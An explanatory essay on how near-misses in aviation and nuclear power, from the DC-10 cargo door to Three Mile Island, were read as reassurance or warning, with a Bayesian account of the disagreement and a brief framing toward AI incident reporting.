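# How near-misses in nuclear power, finance and aviation were read, and what they suggest about ambiguous AI incidents

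## What a near-miss is and why it can be read two ways

A near-miss is an event that could have ended much worse than it did. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works collect reports of near-misses to learn from them, because major accidents in those industries are rare. But people often disagree about whether a near-miss is proof that safeguards work or a warning that they might not work next time. They disagreed in this way about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and about the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In 2026, people are having the same argument about incidents with AI systems.

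Eight times in one month, two aircraft on the ground at John F. Kennedy airport in New York came within three seconds of a possible collision. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports this from surveillance data on four airports, none of which had a taxiway collision between aircraft that month. The eight occasions at Kennedy came out of 148,883 interactions between aircraft. An airline spokesman could truthfully say of any one of the eight that two aircraft converged on a taxiway and nobody was hurt, while a safety inspector could just as truthfully say that they came within three seconds of hitting each other.

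The spokesman gives a reassuring reading, the view that an event shows the safeguards work because the worst did not happen. The inspector gives a warning reading, the view that an event shows the danger is real, because the failure happened at all or because only luck stopped it from getting worse.

### What counts as a near-miss

The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near-miss as a chain of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, adds the condition that there was no damage or injury. That condition would exclude many of the most disputed cases. Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, but it was still a near-miss for anyone who feared a large release of radioactive material.

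In 2014 two nurses at a Dallas hospital caught Ebola from a patient (Sandman 2014). This was an accident for the nurses, but a near-miss for someone who feared an American epidemic. An event is a near-miss only relative to some feared outcome, so a near-miss may still have done real harm, and people with different fears will classify the same event differently. Tamuz describes a blood bank that put staff and money into investigating events that could not have hurt any patient. The blood bank feared a regulatory inspection, which those events could have triggered.

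A precursor is a failure that would lead to disaster if the remaining safeguards also failed, but definitions vary. *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the National Academy of Engineering's record of a workshop across several hazardous industries, deliberately included any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term only for events above a set severity. A high threshold misses dangerous events, especially those that nobody foresaw, while a low one makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. The workshop's committee thought a precise definition might be impossible for a technology that is new or has not yet had a quantitative risk analysis.

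A safeguard is any device, rule or person meant to stop a failure from becoming a disaster. Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a hundred. If a single cause, such as a power cut, can disable both, the figure may be close to one in ten, in which case the second safeguard adds almost no protection. Extra safeguards can also hide signs of danger, because a failure leaves little trace when another safeguard absorbs it. Tamuz takes this point from the political scientist Scott Sagan.

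Even in aviation, where distances can be measured, someone has to decide what counts as a near-miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) says that American rules set no minimum distance for a near midair collision. A pilot or crew member only had to believe that one had occurred. British practice starts from measured distance. *When is a near miss not a near miss?*, by NATS, the United Kingdom's main air traffic control company, says controllers must keep aircraft 3 or 5 miles apart horizontally, depending on the airspace, or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and any breach is recorded as a loss of separation. Strict definitions can also keep a dangerous event off the record. Tamuz describes a near-miss over La Guardia airport in New York that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error.

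### Evidence of danger and evidence of protection

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations learn from events that hardly ever happen. In their best-known example, a pilot avoids a collision. This is evidence that the danger is real, since two aircraft were on course to hit each other, but it is equally evidence that the protection is good, since they did not hit. The event itself doesn't show which should weigh more. An organisation still has to agree on an interpretation if it wants to act, and March and colleagues saw that it has to balance this need to agree with the separate need to be right.

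The National Academy of Engineering makes the same point about precursors in general, drawing on 1990 work by Bier and Mosleh. A precursor that is not followed by an accident is a sign of both risk and safety. Some people will conclude that the system is safer than they had thought, and the committee adds that they may be correct.

Engineers who train self-driving cars use near-misses as examples of both a dangerous situation and a manoeuvre that got the car out of it. Henry Liu (2026), who directs the transportation research institute at the University of Michigan, reports that training on crashes and near-misses together works better than training on crashes alone.

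How a near-miss is read depends largely on why no accident happened. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions*, a US government table, uses this to classify encounters. An encounter is critical if chance kept the aircraft apart, usually by less than 100 feet. A less severe class covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, and another covers those where direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. Brooker (2005), in *Reducing mid-air collision risk in controlled airspace*, similarly calls a situation hazardous when the system did not control the outcome. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, which deals with natural disasters, goes further and reserves the term near-miss for escapes by chance. That definition would exclude a collision avoided by a pilot's skilful swerve, and with it much of the reassuring evidence.

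Somebody has to investigate to find out why the worst did not happen. March and colleagues described two ways to learn more from a small number of past events, which were to study each event in much richer detail and to simulate events that have not occurred. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), citing March, still recommends the first to airlines because commercial aviation now has so few accidents that waiting for one gives them very few chances to learn.

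### How two careful observers can disagree

Both readings can be correct, because the yearly risk of an accident depends on two things. It is the number of precursors per year multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail when a precursor occurs. If a plant has one precursor every ten years, and its safeguards fail in one precursor out of a hundred, its risk is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 per year.

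Nobody knows either number exactly, but an observer can assign probabilities to a range of possible values for each and update them with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Using two textbook distributions keeps the calculations short.

A gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* can represent an observer's belief about the yearly rate of precursors. That belief is roughly equivalent to having counted *a* precursors in *b* years. The best estimate of the rate is *a* / *b*. Each new precursor adds one to *a*, and each new year of observation adds one to *b*.

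We can model the chance that the safeguards fail with a beta distribution whose parameters, *c* and *d*, likewise represent the numbers of past failures and successes. The best estimate is *c* / (*c* + *d*), and each new success adds one to *d*.

Observer A expects one precursor every hundred years (gamma 1, 100) and thinks the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing when one occurs (beta 1, 9). Observer B expects a precursor every ten years (gamma 10, 100) and puts the chance of safeguard failure at 1%, but on very little evidence (beta 0.01, 0.99). B therefore believes that the safeguards are very probably close to perfect, with a small chance that they are badly flawed. Both observers start with an accident risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. They then observe a year in which one precursor occurs and the safeguards hold.

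| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors per year | 1/100 = 0.0100 | 2/101 = 0.0198 | 10/100 = 0.1000 | 11/101 = 0.1089 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 1/10 = 0.1000 | 1/11 = 0.0909 | 0.01/1 = 0.0100 | 0.01/2 = 0.0050 |
| Risk per 1,000 years | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.54 |

A expected one precursor in a century and saw one within a year, so A's estimate of their rate almost doubles. A's estimate of the chance that the safeguards fail drops only from 10% to about 9%, because it already rested on the equivalent of ten trials and this adds one more success. Overall, A is more worried than before. B already expected precursors, so another one raises B's estimate of their rate by only 9%. But B's opinion of the safeguards rested on the equivalent of a single trial, so a second one that goes well halves B's estimate of the chance that they fail, and B is reassured.

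Both observers applied the same rule correctly to the same facts, but they were unsure of different things beforehand. As a rough guide, one harmless precursor raises an observer's estimate if they knew more about the safeguards than about the rate (when *c* + *d* is larger than *a*), and lowers it if they knew less.

Sandman described much the same contrast in words. Sandman suggests that safety professionals know the ratio of near-misses to accidents, so they take more near-misses to mean more accidents to come. Most other people do not know the ratio, so they treat each near-miss without an accident as evidence that accidents seldom follow. After a hundred of them, it is reasonable to think that the misses were never very near. Sandman offered this as a hypothesis and had found no study that tested it.

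### What would bring them together

More data of the same kind would bring the two estimates closer together. Suppose A and B now see 1,000 further years of operation, pooled from many similar plants, with 50 precursors and one failure of the safeguards. A's estimate falls to about 1.5 in 1,000 and B's rises to about 1.1. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the estimates nearly agree, at 1.07 and 1.01. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pools precursor reports from all American plants for a similar reason, since serious precursors are too rare at any single plant to provide enough data.

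Tamuz warns, however, that the number of voluntary reports rises and falls with the incentives to report, so counting them cannot give the rate. Sandman points out that after a tank explodes, investigators nearly always find earlier near-misses at that tank but seldom check whether the tanks that did not explode had just as many.

The reason an accident didn't happen can matter more than a long record. The calculation above assumed that the safeguards held. If an investigation shows that they all failed and only luck prevented the accident, the event counts as a failure instead of a success. The estimates then describe how often a precursor gets past every safeguard, leaving only luck to prevent an accident. A's figure becomes 3.6 in 1,000 per year. B's jumps to about 55 in 1,000, because B had always allowed for a small chance that the safeguards were badly flawed and has now seen them fail.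 B, who had been the more reassured of the two, is now far more alarmed than A. In a real dispute, it therefore makes sense to establish what prevented the accident before arguing over what the event means.

A and B would also need to know whether the safeguards can fail together. Bayesian work on precursors has dealt with this at length. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulation to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from precursors when accidents are sparse. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) addresses a weakness in the simple sum, which is that a safety system's chance of failing in normal conditions generally differs from its chance of failing in an accident. A safeguard that passes every routine test may still be unreliable in an accident, so an analyst needs a joint distribution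 that links the two probabilities.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied the method beyond power plants in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which models false alarms of missile attack in the American and Russian warning systems. They treated the false alarms as precursors and the decisions between an alarm and a launch as safeguards. For each decision, they began by assuming that every probability of failure between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If the decision has not gone wrong in *n* alarms, this gives a best estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for its chance of failure. Their median for the yearly probability of a launch in error was 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, and they advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

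When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because fewer harmless alarms also meant less evidence that the checks hold. To illustrate with round numbers, thirty harmless alarms in thirty years give a yearly chance of 1 × 1/32, about 3.1%, that an alarm gets past the check. Fifteen harmless alarms in the same period give 0.5 × 1/17, about 2.9%. Like the avoided collision, a harmless alarm is evidence both of danger and that the safeguards work, but this is not an argument for having more false alarms.

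### Readings prevail with one audience at a time

A and B are individuals with nothing at stake, but most near-misses have several audiences, each with its own fears and ways to act. Regulators write rules, companies decide whether to change how they operate, courts assign liability, and the public gives or withholds its trust. One audience can accept a reading that another rejects or never hears.

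Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for pilots and controllers, noticed that skilled pilots following Boeing 757s at the prescribed distance had almost lost control in the planes' wake turbulence. The analysts took this as a warning. Tamuz recounts that their data did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, and that the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents.

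If a company recorded a precursor and did nothing, the record can increase its liability after an accident, and lawyers can often obtain such reports as evidence. The National Academy of Engineering found that some organisations were reluctant to set up formal reporting for this reason and might prefer spoken notice to written. Staff may therefore see a near-miss as a warning without saying so in the company's files. The threat of punishment can similarly discourage individuals from reporting. A pilot who reported a near-miss to the Federal Aviation Administration's own near-collision system could face enforcement based on that report, but reporting the same near-miss to the NASA scheme could make the pilot eligible for immunity.

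How the public reads a near-miss depends heavily on what it already believes about the industry. Tamuz notes that nuclear power, unlike aviation and health care, faces a hostile public that doubts whether the industry can operate safely, so a reassuring account of a reactor event meets more resistance than a similar account from an airline. Inside a workplace, the bias may be the opposite. Workers may take a near-miss as good news even when a safety manager describes it as a warning, and experiments on near-misses suggest that this is the more common response.

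An organisation can also give both readings at once, each to a different audience. NATS investigates every loss of separation, while telling the public that the vast majority are minor and carry no risk of collision, and that many layers of procedure and technology exist to catch mistakes.

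## 1972–1978: near-misses in aviation and nuclear power before Three Mile Island

In the seven years before Three Mile Island, two American airline crews and two American nuclear plants escaped disasters that specialists then described accurately in writing. All but one of these near-misses, a fire at a nuclear plant in Alabama, were followed by an accident with a similar cause. A cargo door fault that a DC-10 crew survived in 1972 killed 346 people in 1974. A misunderstanding that a United Airlines crew survived in the autumn of 1974 killed 92 people a few weeks later. Operators at an Ohio reactor made a mistake in 1977 that did no harm, but the same mistake helped destroy a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979.

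### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10, a wide-body airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, entered service in August 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so four latches had to hold it shut against the air pressure inside the aircraft. A handle on the outside slid a pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle. The vent door would then stay open, preventing the aircraft from building up pressure, and the warning light would stay on. All three safeguards depended on the same mechanical linkage, which could bend.

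On 12 June 1972 in Detroit, the door latches on American Airlines Flight 96 did not close fully because low voltage had weakened the motor that drove them. The agent closing the door could not move the handle, so he forced it with his knee. The vent door ended up crooked, and he pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, published its findings in *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). Tests for the report showed that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle with no pins in place. Forcing the handle could also bend the mechanism and trip the switch that turned off the warning light.

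The door blew off at 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost pressure at once but the cabin above it did not, and the pressure difference broke the cabin floor. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so Captain Bryce McCormick lost the rudder, the rear engine and much of his control over the aircraft's pitch. He still landed in Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries.

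McCormick's own preparation and an empty lounge saved them, rather than any safeguard the designers had provided. McCormick had worried about the DC-10's lack of a manual backup for its hydraulic controls. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*, he had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer with the engines alone. The section of floor over the hold was part of a lounge, with no seats or passengers on it at the time, so it fell only partway and left some of the cables working.

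The NTSB took the event as a warning. On 6 July 1972 it recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were engaged. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would survive if a door opened for any reason. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were already checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

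McDonnell Douglas called the Windsor blowout an isolated incident, although three airlines had already told the company that the latch motors were failing. A company bulletin on 30 May, two weeks before the blowout, recommended heavier wiring and mentioned no consequence of the failures other than flight delays.

FAA staff had drafted an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey by law. Shaffer instead agreed with the head of the company's Douglas division that the company would issue service bulletins, which airlines could decline. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* later reported this as a "gentleman's agreement". Shaffer maintained that a bulletin was as effective as a directive. But Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cited congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin went out. Time's reporters suggested that the company may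 have wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The FAA's later history of the accident describes three manufacturers competing for a market that many people thought too small for all of them.

Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, a subcontractor that made parts of the DC-10, had meanwhile predicted what would happen. On 27 June 1972 he wrote to his supervisor that a door had blown out in a ground test in 1970 and the floor had collapsed then too. He expected cargo doors to come open at some point in the aircraft's twenty or more years of service, and this to usually destroy the aircraft. *Designed for Disaster* (Design News, 2009) recounts that Applegate added that even a perfect door would leave the floor exposed to a bomb or a collision. Convair's management did not pass the memo on, reasoning that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem. Which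 company would pay for changes was also in question.

On 3 March 1974 the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off at about 11,000 feet, ten minutes after take-off from Paris. This aircraft had rows of occupied seats above the hold, and under their weight the floor collapsed further than it had over Windsor. It cut the control cables, leaving the crew unable to control the aircraft. All 346 people aboard died. According to factory records, McDonnell Douglas had fitted a plate to stop anyone from forcing the door handle, but investigators found none. The company had also added a small window through which ground staff could check the pins. The man who closed the door in Paris could not read the instructions beside it, and nobody had taught him what the window was for.

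The French commission of inquiry concluded that all of these risks had been evident since Windsor and that no effective correction had followed. It recommended mandatory directives whenever safety was at serious risk, regardless of cost.

A directive in 1972 might have saved the Turkish aircraft. Design News argues that it probably would have. The FAA is less sure, because the records wrongly showed that the work had been done, and an airline that trusted them would have believed it was complying. The FAA's doubt is reasonable about the missing plate, but it does not apply to the floor vents, which the NTSB had asked for and the 1972 bulletins left out. Vents of adequate size would have protected the cables even with a badly closed door.

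Three days after the crash, the FAA issued its first mandatory order on the door, which mostly required the changes described in the 1972 bulletins. The NTSB replied in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) that this fell short of what it had asked for after Windsor, and pressed for a redesigned lock that McDonnell Douglas had offered since October 1973. The FAA required that lock later in March, and in 1975 it ordered stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners. But it did not review the cargo doors of other aircraft types until 1989, after a door on a United Airlines Boeing 747 opened in flight and nine passengers died.

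### Flight 514 and the reporting system that followed

On 1 December 1974 a controller told the crew of TWA Flight 514, still 44 nautical miles from Dulles airport near Washington, that they were "cleared for the approach". The crew took this to mean that the path ahead was clear and that they could descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The controller assumed that the pilots would stay above the terrain. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided that it applied to a route the aircraft was not on. The Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in cloud, 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

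The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend, which the investigators traced to unclear air traffic procedures. They also criticised the FAA for failing to resolve confusing terminology it had known about for several years. FAA witnesses testified that they had been unaware of any misunderstanding, but the investigators rejected this because several organisations had already raised the problem.

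About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a United crew approaching the same runway had received the same clearance and made the same early descent, but missed the mountain. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reproduces the NTSB's account of the United incident. United learned of it through an anonymous safety programme it had recently set up, and warned its own pilots. The airline read its near-miss correctly and acted quickly, but the warning did not reach TWA.

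After the crash, the FAA told airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and it changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude restrictions with this kind of clearance. About five months after the crash, it also invited pilots and controllers to send it reports of hazards, as Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts. But pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which knew aviation but could not punish anyone, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

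The system gives people who file reports two protections. First, it keeps them anonymous. Their name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form so that NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can call with questions. The analysts then stamp the strip with the date, post it back and remove identifying details from the report before it enters the database. Second, FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports for enforcement. Reports of accidents and crimes get no such protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

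The other protection is a limited immunity, which matters if the FAA learns about a violation another way, such as from radar. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The pilot can use the stamped strip to prove the report was made in time. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. It was broader until the FAA narrowed it in 1979.

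These rules let NASA use a near-miss as data without passing judgment on it. An investigation into one pilot's mistake has to decide whether the pilot was at fault, and an airline that discusses it in public will want to show that its safeguards worked. NASA's analysts do not have to settle either question. They need to know what happened, what the people involved believed at the time and whether anyone else has described something similar. Had the system existed in October 1974, the United report could have gone to every airline as a description of a confusing phrase, without anyone first deciding how close the aircraft had come to the mountain or who should have prevented it.

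NASA can alert the FAA but cannot make it act, as the delay over the Boeing 757s showed. Still, the system removed the two obstacles that mattered before Flight 514, fear of punishment and the lack of a channel between airlines. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents copy it for this reason.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

Nuclear power was popular at first. In a 1956 poll, 69% of respondents had no fear of a nuclear plant in their community. By the mid-1970s, nuclear power was the subject of a bitter national argument, which *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) traces in detail. Both sides therefore had an interpretation ready when a plant caught fire.

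On 22 March 1975, two reactors were running at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Beneath the control room, workers were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall. They used a candle flame to check for draughts, and it set fire to the foam sealant. Workers had started small fires this way before, including one two days earlier, and had put them out. This one spread through the wall, burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

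Unit 1 had several emergency cooling systems, with separate pumps and power supplies, in keeping with defence in depth. But their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all. The designers had also not treated the control room's indicator lamps as safety equipment, and the wires to those lamps connected circuits that should have been separate. Unit 1 lost the use of all its emergency cooling systems.

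The operators kept the fuel covered by improvising. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure in the reactor until a pump that was not part of any emergency system could push water in. In the evening they lost control of those valves for several hours, and the pressure rose again. A small pump that normally served the control rods was then the only one still delivering water. At its lowest, the water stood about four feet above the fuel, compared with more than sixteen feet normally. A local fire chief had advised early on putting water on the fire, but plant managers feared electrical damage and refused for hours, and the fire was out soon after they agreed.

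No fuel melted and nobody outside the plant was harmed. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review group concluded in 1976 that fires this disruptive were improbable and that other plants did not need operating restrictions, though it called for better fire protection. Officials saw Browns Ferry as a safe shutdown under very bad conditions. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that one candle had disabled safeguards whose value depended on their not failing together.

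The two sides agreed on almost all the facts but differed over what to count as a safeguard. If only the emergency cooling systems count, the safeguards failed and the event belongs with the failures in the previous section's calculation. If an ordinary pump and a resourceful crew also count, the safeguards worked. The official view has some merit, since a reactor with many ways of getting water into it is safer than one with few. But the NRC had licensed the plant based on its emergency systems, and nobody had estimated in advance how likely the crew was to succeed without them.

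The Reactor Safety Study tried to estimate how likely a reactor's core was to melt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it for the government from 1972 to 1975. His team drew event trees, which begin with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the chances of all the sequences that end in a melted core gives the overall risk. The team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of operation of a single reactor.

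The Browns Ferry fire happened after the team had published its draft, so the final version, in October 1975, covered it separately. The team estimated that similar fires added about 1 in 100,000 to each reactor's yearly chance of a core melt. This was a fifth of the existing estimate and small compared with the uncertainty in it, so the team did not change its conclusions.

That figure implies that such a fire was very unlikely to melt a core. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then and had already had one such fire. If fires like it come once in 300 reactor-years, a risk of 1 in 100,000 means that only about one in 330 would melt a core. In 1982, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory re-examined the same fire for the NRC and put the chance of severe core damage above one in ten. The two studies defined the damage differently, but this explains little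 of such a large gap. Most of it comes from different judgements about how likely the crew was to keep finding a working pump.

In 1978 a review committee appointed by the NRC reported that Rasmussen's method was sound but that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

The NRC issued new fire guidelines in 1976 and stricter, binding rules in 1980. Plants had to keep at least one set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown free of fire damage, for example by separating the cables of duplicate systems with a three-hour fire barrier. Officials who thought the fire had ended well still adopted much of what the critics wanted, though it took them five years.

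### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Normally the water level in this tank shows roughly how much water is in the whole system. But when there is a leak at the top of the tank, the level can rise while the reactor is losing water, because the drop in pressure makes water elsewhere in the system boil, and the steam pushes water up into the tank.

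The operators saw the level rise and turned off the emergency pumps that were adding water. They had been trained to do this, because a completely full pressuriser can no longer control the pressure. After about twenty minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing another valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so the fuel was producing relatively little heat and was not damaged.

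Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo on 1 November that the company tell its customers when it was safe to turn the pumps off. A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. This was true, but Kelly was worried about the training itself. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned in a stronger memo that the same mistake at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted operators to leave the pumps on until the cooling water was well below its boiling point.

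No instruction went out in the 13 months between Dunn's memo and Three Mile Island, although no manager decided against sending one. The department that dealt with customers worried that Dunn's advice could fill the pressuriser completely and damage the pipes. In August it raised this with another manager, who did not resolve it. Dunn thought the matter was in hand. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), called this a lack of "closure". People at the company and the NRC often raised important safety questions and studied them to some extent, but nobody carried them through to a decision or told the operators.

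The Commission also explained why the question had so little urgency. Engineers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which equipment would have to handle automatically. They assumed that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive a small leak. But a small leak develops slowly, which gives operators time to intervene, and they may do so wrongly. Rasmussen's team had already found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large ones. The Commission wrote that after years without harm to any member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction.

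### Where the warnings stopped

Understanding these warnings did not require unusual foresight. Windsor and Davis-Besse each revealed a specific fault, and engineers proposed a specific remedy for each within months. United's safety staff understood their crew's mistake in time to warn the airline's pilots before the TWA crash. Even at Browns Ferry, both officials and critics could see that the cables had been too close together.

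The warnings failed at different points. The NTSB's recommendations on the DC-10 reached an official who could have acted on them but preferred a voluntary arrangement. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. At Babcock & Wilcox, a technical objection that engineers could have settled in a few days went unanswered for months. A scheme like NASA's would have helped United's warning reach other airlines, but it would have done little for the DC-10, since the FAA already knew about the door.

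Hindsight makes these warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. Applegate's memo became public because relatives of the Paris victims sued, and Dunn's became famous because a presidential commission was investigating an accident. Nobody has collected the equally alarming memos about aircraft and reactors that went on to run safely for decades, so it is hard to say how often ignoring such a memo turns out to be wrong. The managers in these cases did not need to know that, because the warnings could be checked directly. Anyone who doubted the NTSB could push on a DC-10 door handle with 120 pounds of force and see whether it closed, and engineers could calculate whether a full pressuriser would damage the pipes.

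Browns Ferry is harder to judge. No American nuclear plant has had a comparable fire since 1975, which could be because the new rules worked or because such fires were already improbable, as the NRC's review group believed.

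## 1979: the Three Mile Island accident and the two readings of it

Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse operators turned off their emergency pumps without causing harm, a crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor at 97% of full power. The accident wrecked the reactor and cost at least a billion dollars, but so little radiation escaped that investigators did not expect to ever detect an effect on physical health. Walker, who was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, considers it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Within ten days, columnists were citing it both as proof that reactors were safe and as proof that the public had been misled about them.

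### How the reactor worked

The plant's second unit heated water with about 100 tons of uranium, packed into 36,816 thin metal tubes called fuel rods. Pumps pushed water past the rods at a pressure high enough to stop it from boiling. The hot water passed through steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate loop, and the steam drove a turbine.

Control rods could stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel would still give off heat, at first about 6% as much as before the shutdown. The core, which held the fuel rods, therefore had to stay under water. If the water boiled away, the fuel rods' zirconium alloy casing would begin to react with steam at about 2,200°F, which would damage the rods and produce hydrogen. The uranium fuel would melt at about 5,200°F.

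Three barriers separated the fuel from the public: the casing of the fuel rods, the steel vessel and pipes that held the cooling water, and the containment building, whose concrete walls were four feet thick.

### From the first pump to the closed valve

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reconstructed the morning of 28 March 1979 almost minute by minute. Maintenance workers had been clearing a blockage in the equipment that purified water for the steam generators. Water probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before, and the valves closed. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps supplying the steam generators began to stop.

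The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. The reactor's cooling water could no longer give up its heat, so it expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let some of it out. After eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. After 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

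Emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of their two lines blocked the water. Someone may have forgotten to reopen these valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. An operator found the valves closed and opened them after eight minutes. The delay did not affect the outcome much, but it distracted the crew from the open relief valve.

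Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure set off the high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system. They forced about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The water level in the pressuriser was rising, as it had at Davis-Besse, and these operators had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill. About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within another minute or so, the water in the reactor began to boil.

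The crew had other clues, but more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. One of the plant's procedures gave 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as the sign of an open valve, and the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor discounted this because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and he was used to readings of about 198°F. Soon after 5 a.m. the four main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators had turned them all off by 5:41 to protect them from damage.

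At 6:22 a.m. somebody closed a backup valve on the same pipe and stopped the leak, two hours and 22 minutes after it began. It is still unclear whose idea this was. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the plant, had asked about the backup valve on a conference call shortly after 6. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

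The reactor was still short of water after the valve was closed, but the operators waited almost another hour before turning the injection pumps back up. They ran them for 18 minutes and did not return to steady injection until 8:26. By then as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core had been above the water, which did not cover it again until about 10:30. An attempt to lower the pressure later that morning uncovered part of the core again.

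At 1:50 p.m., hydrogen from the damaged fuel rods exploded inside the containment. People in the control room heard a thud and thought it was a ventilation damper. A chart recorded a pressure jump of 28 pounds per square inch, which supervisors attributed to a faulty instrument. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

### The hydrogen scare and the advice to leave

By Wednesday evening the reactor seemed stable. On Friday 30 March, operators released gas from a tank through pipework they knew was leaking. NRC officials misinterpreted a reading of the resulting burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, Governor Richard Thornburgh and the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, eventually agreed on a narrower precaution. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to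 leave. Surveys later suggested that about 140,000 people left the area, many times more than his advice covered.

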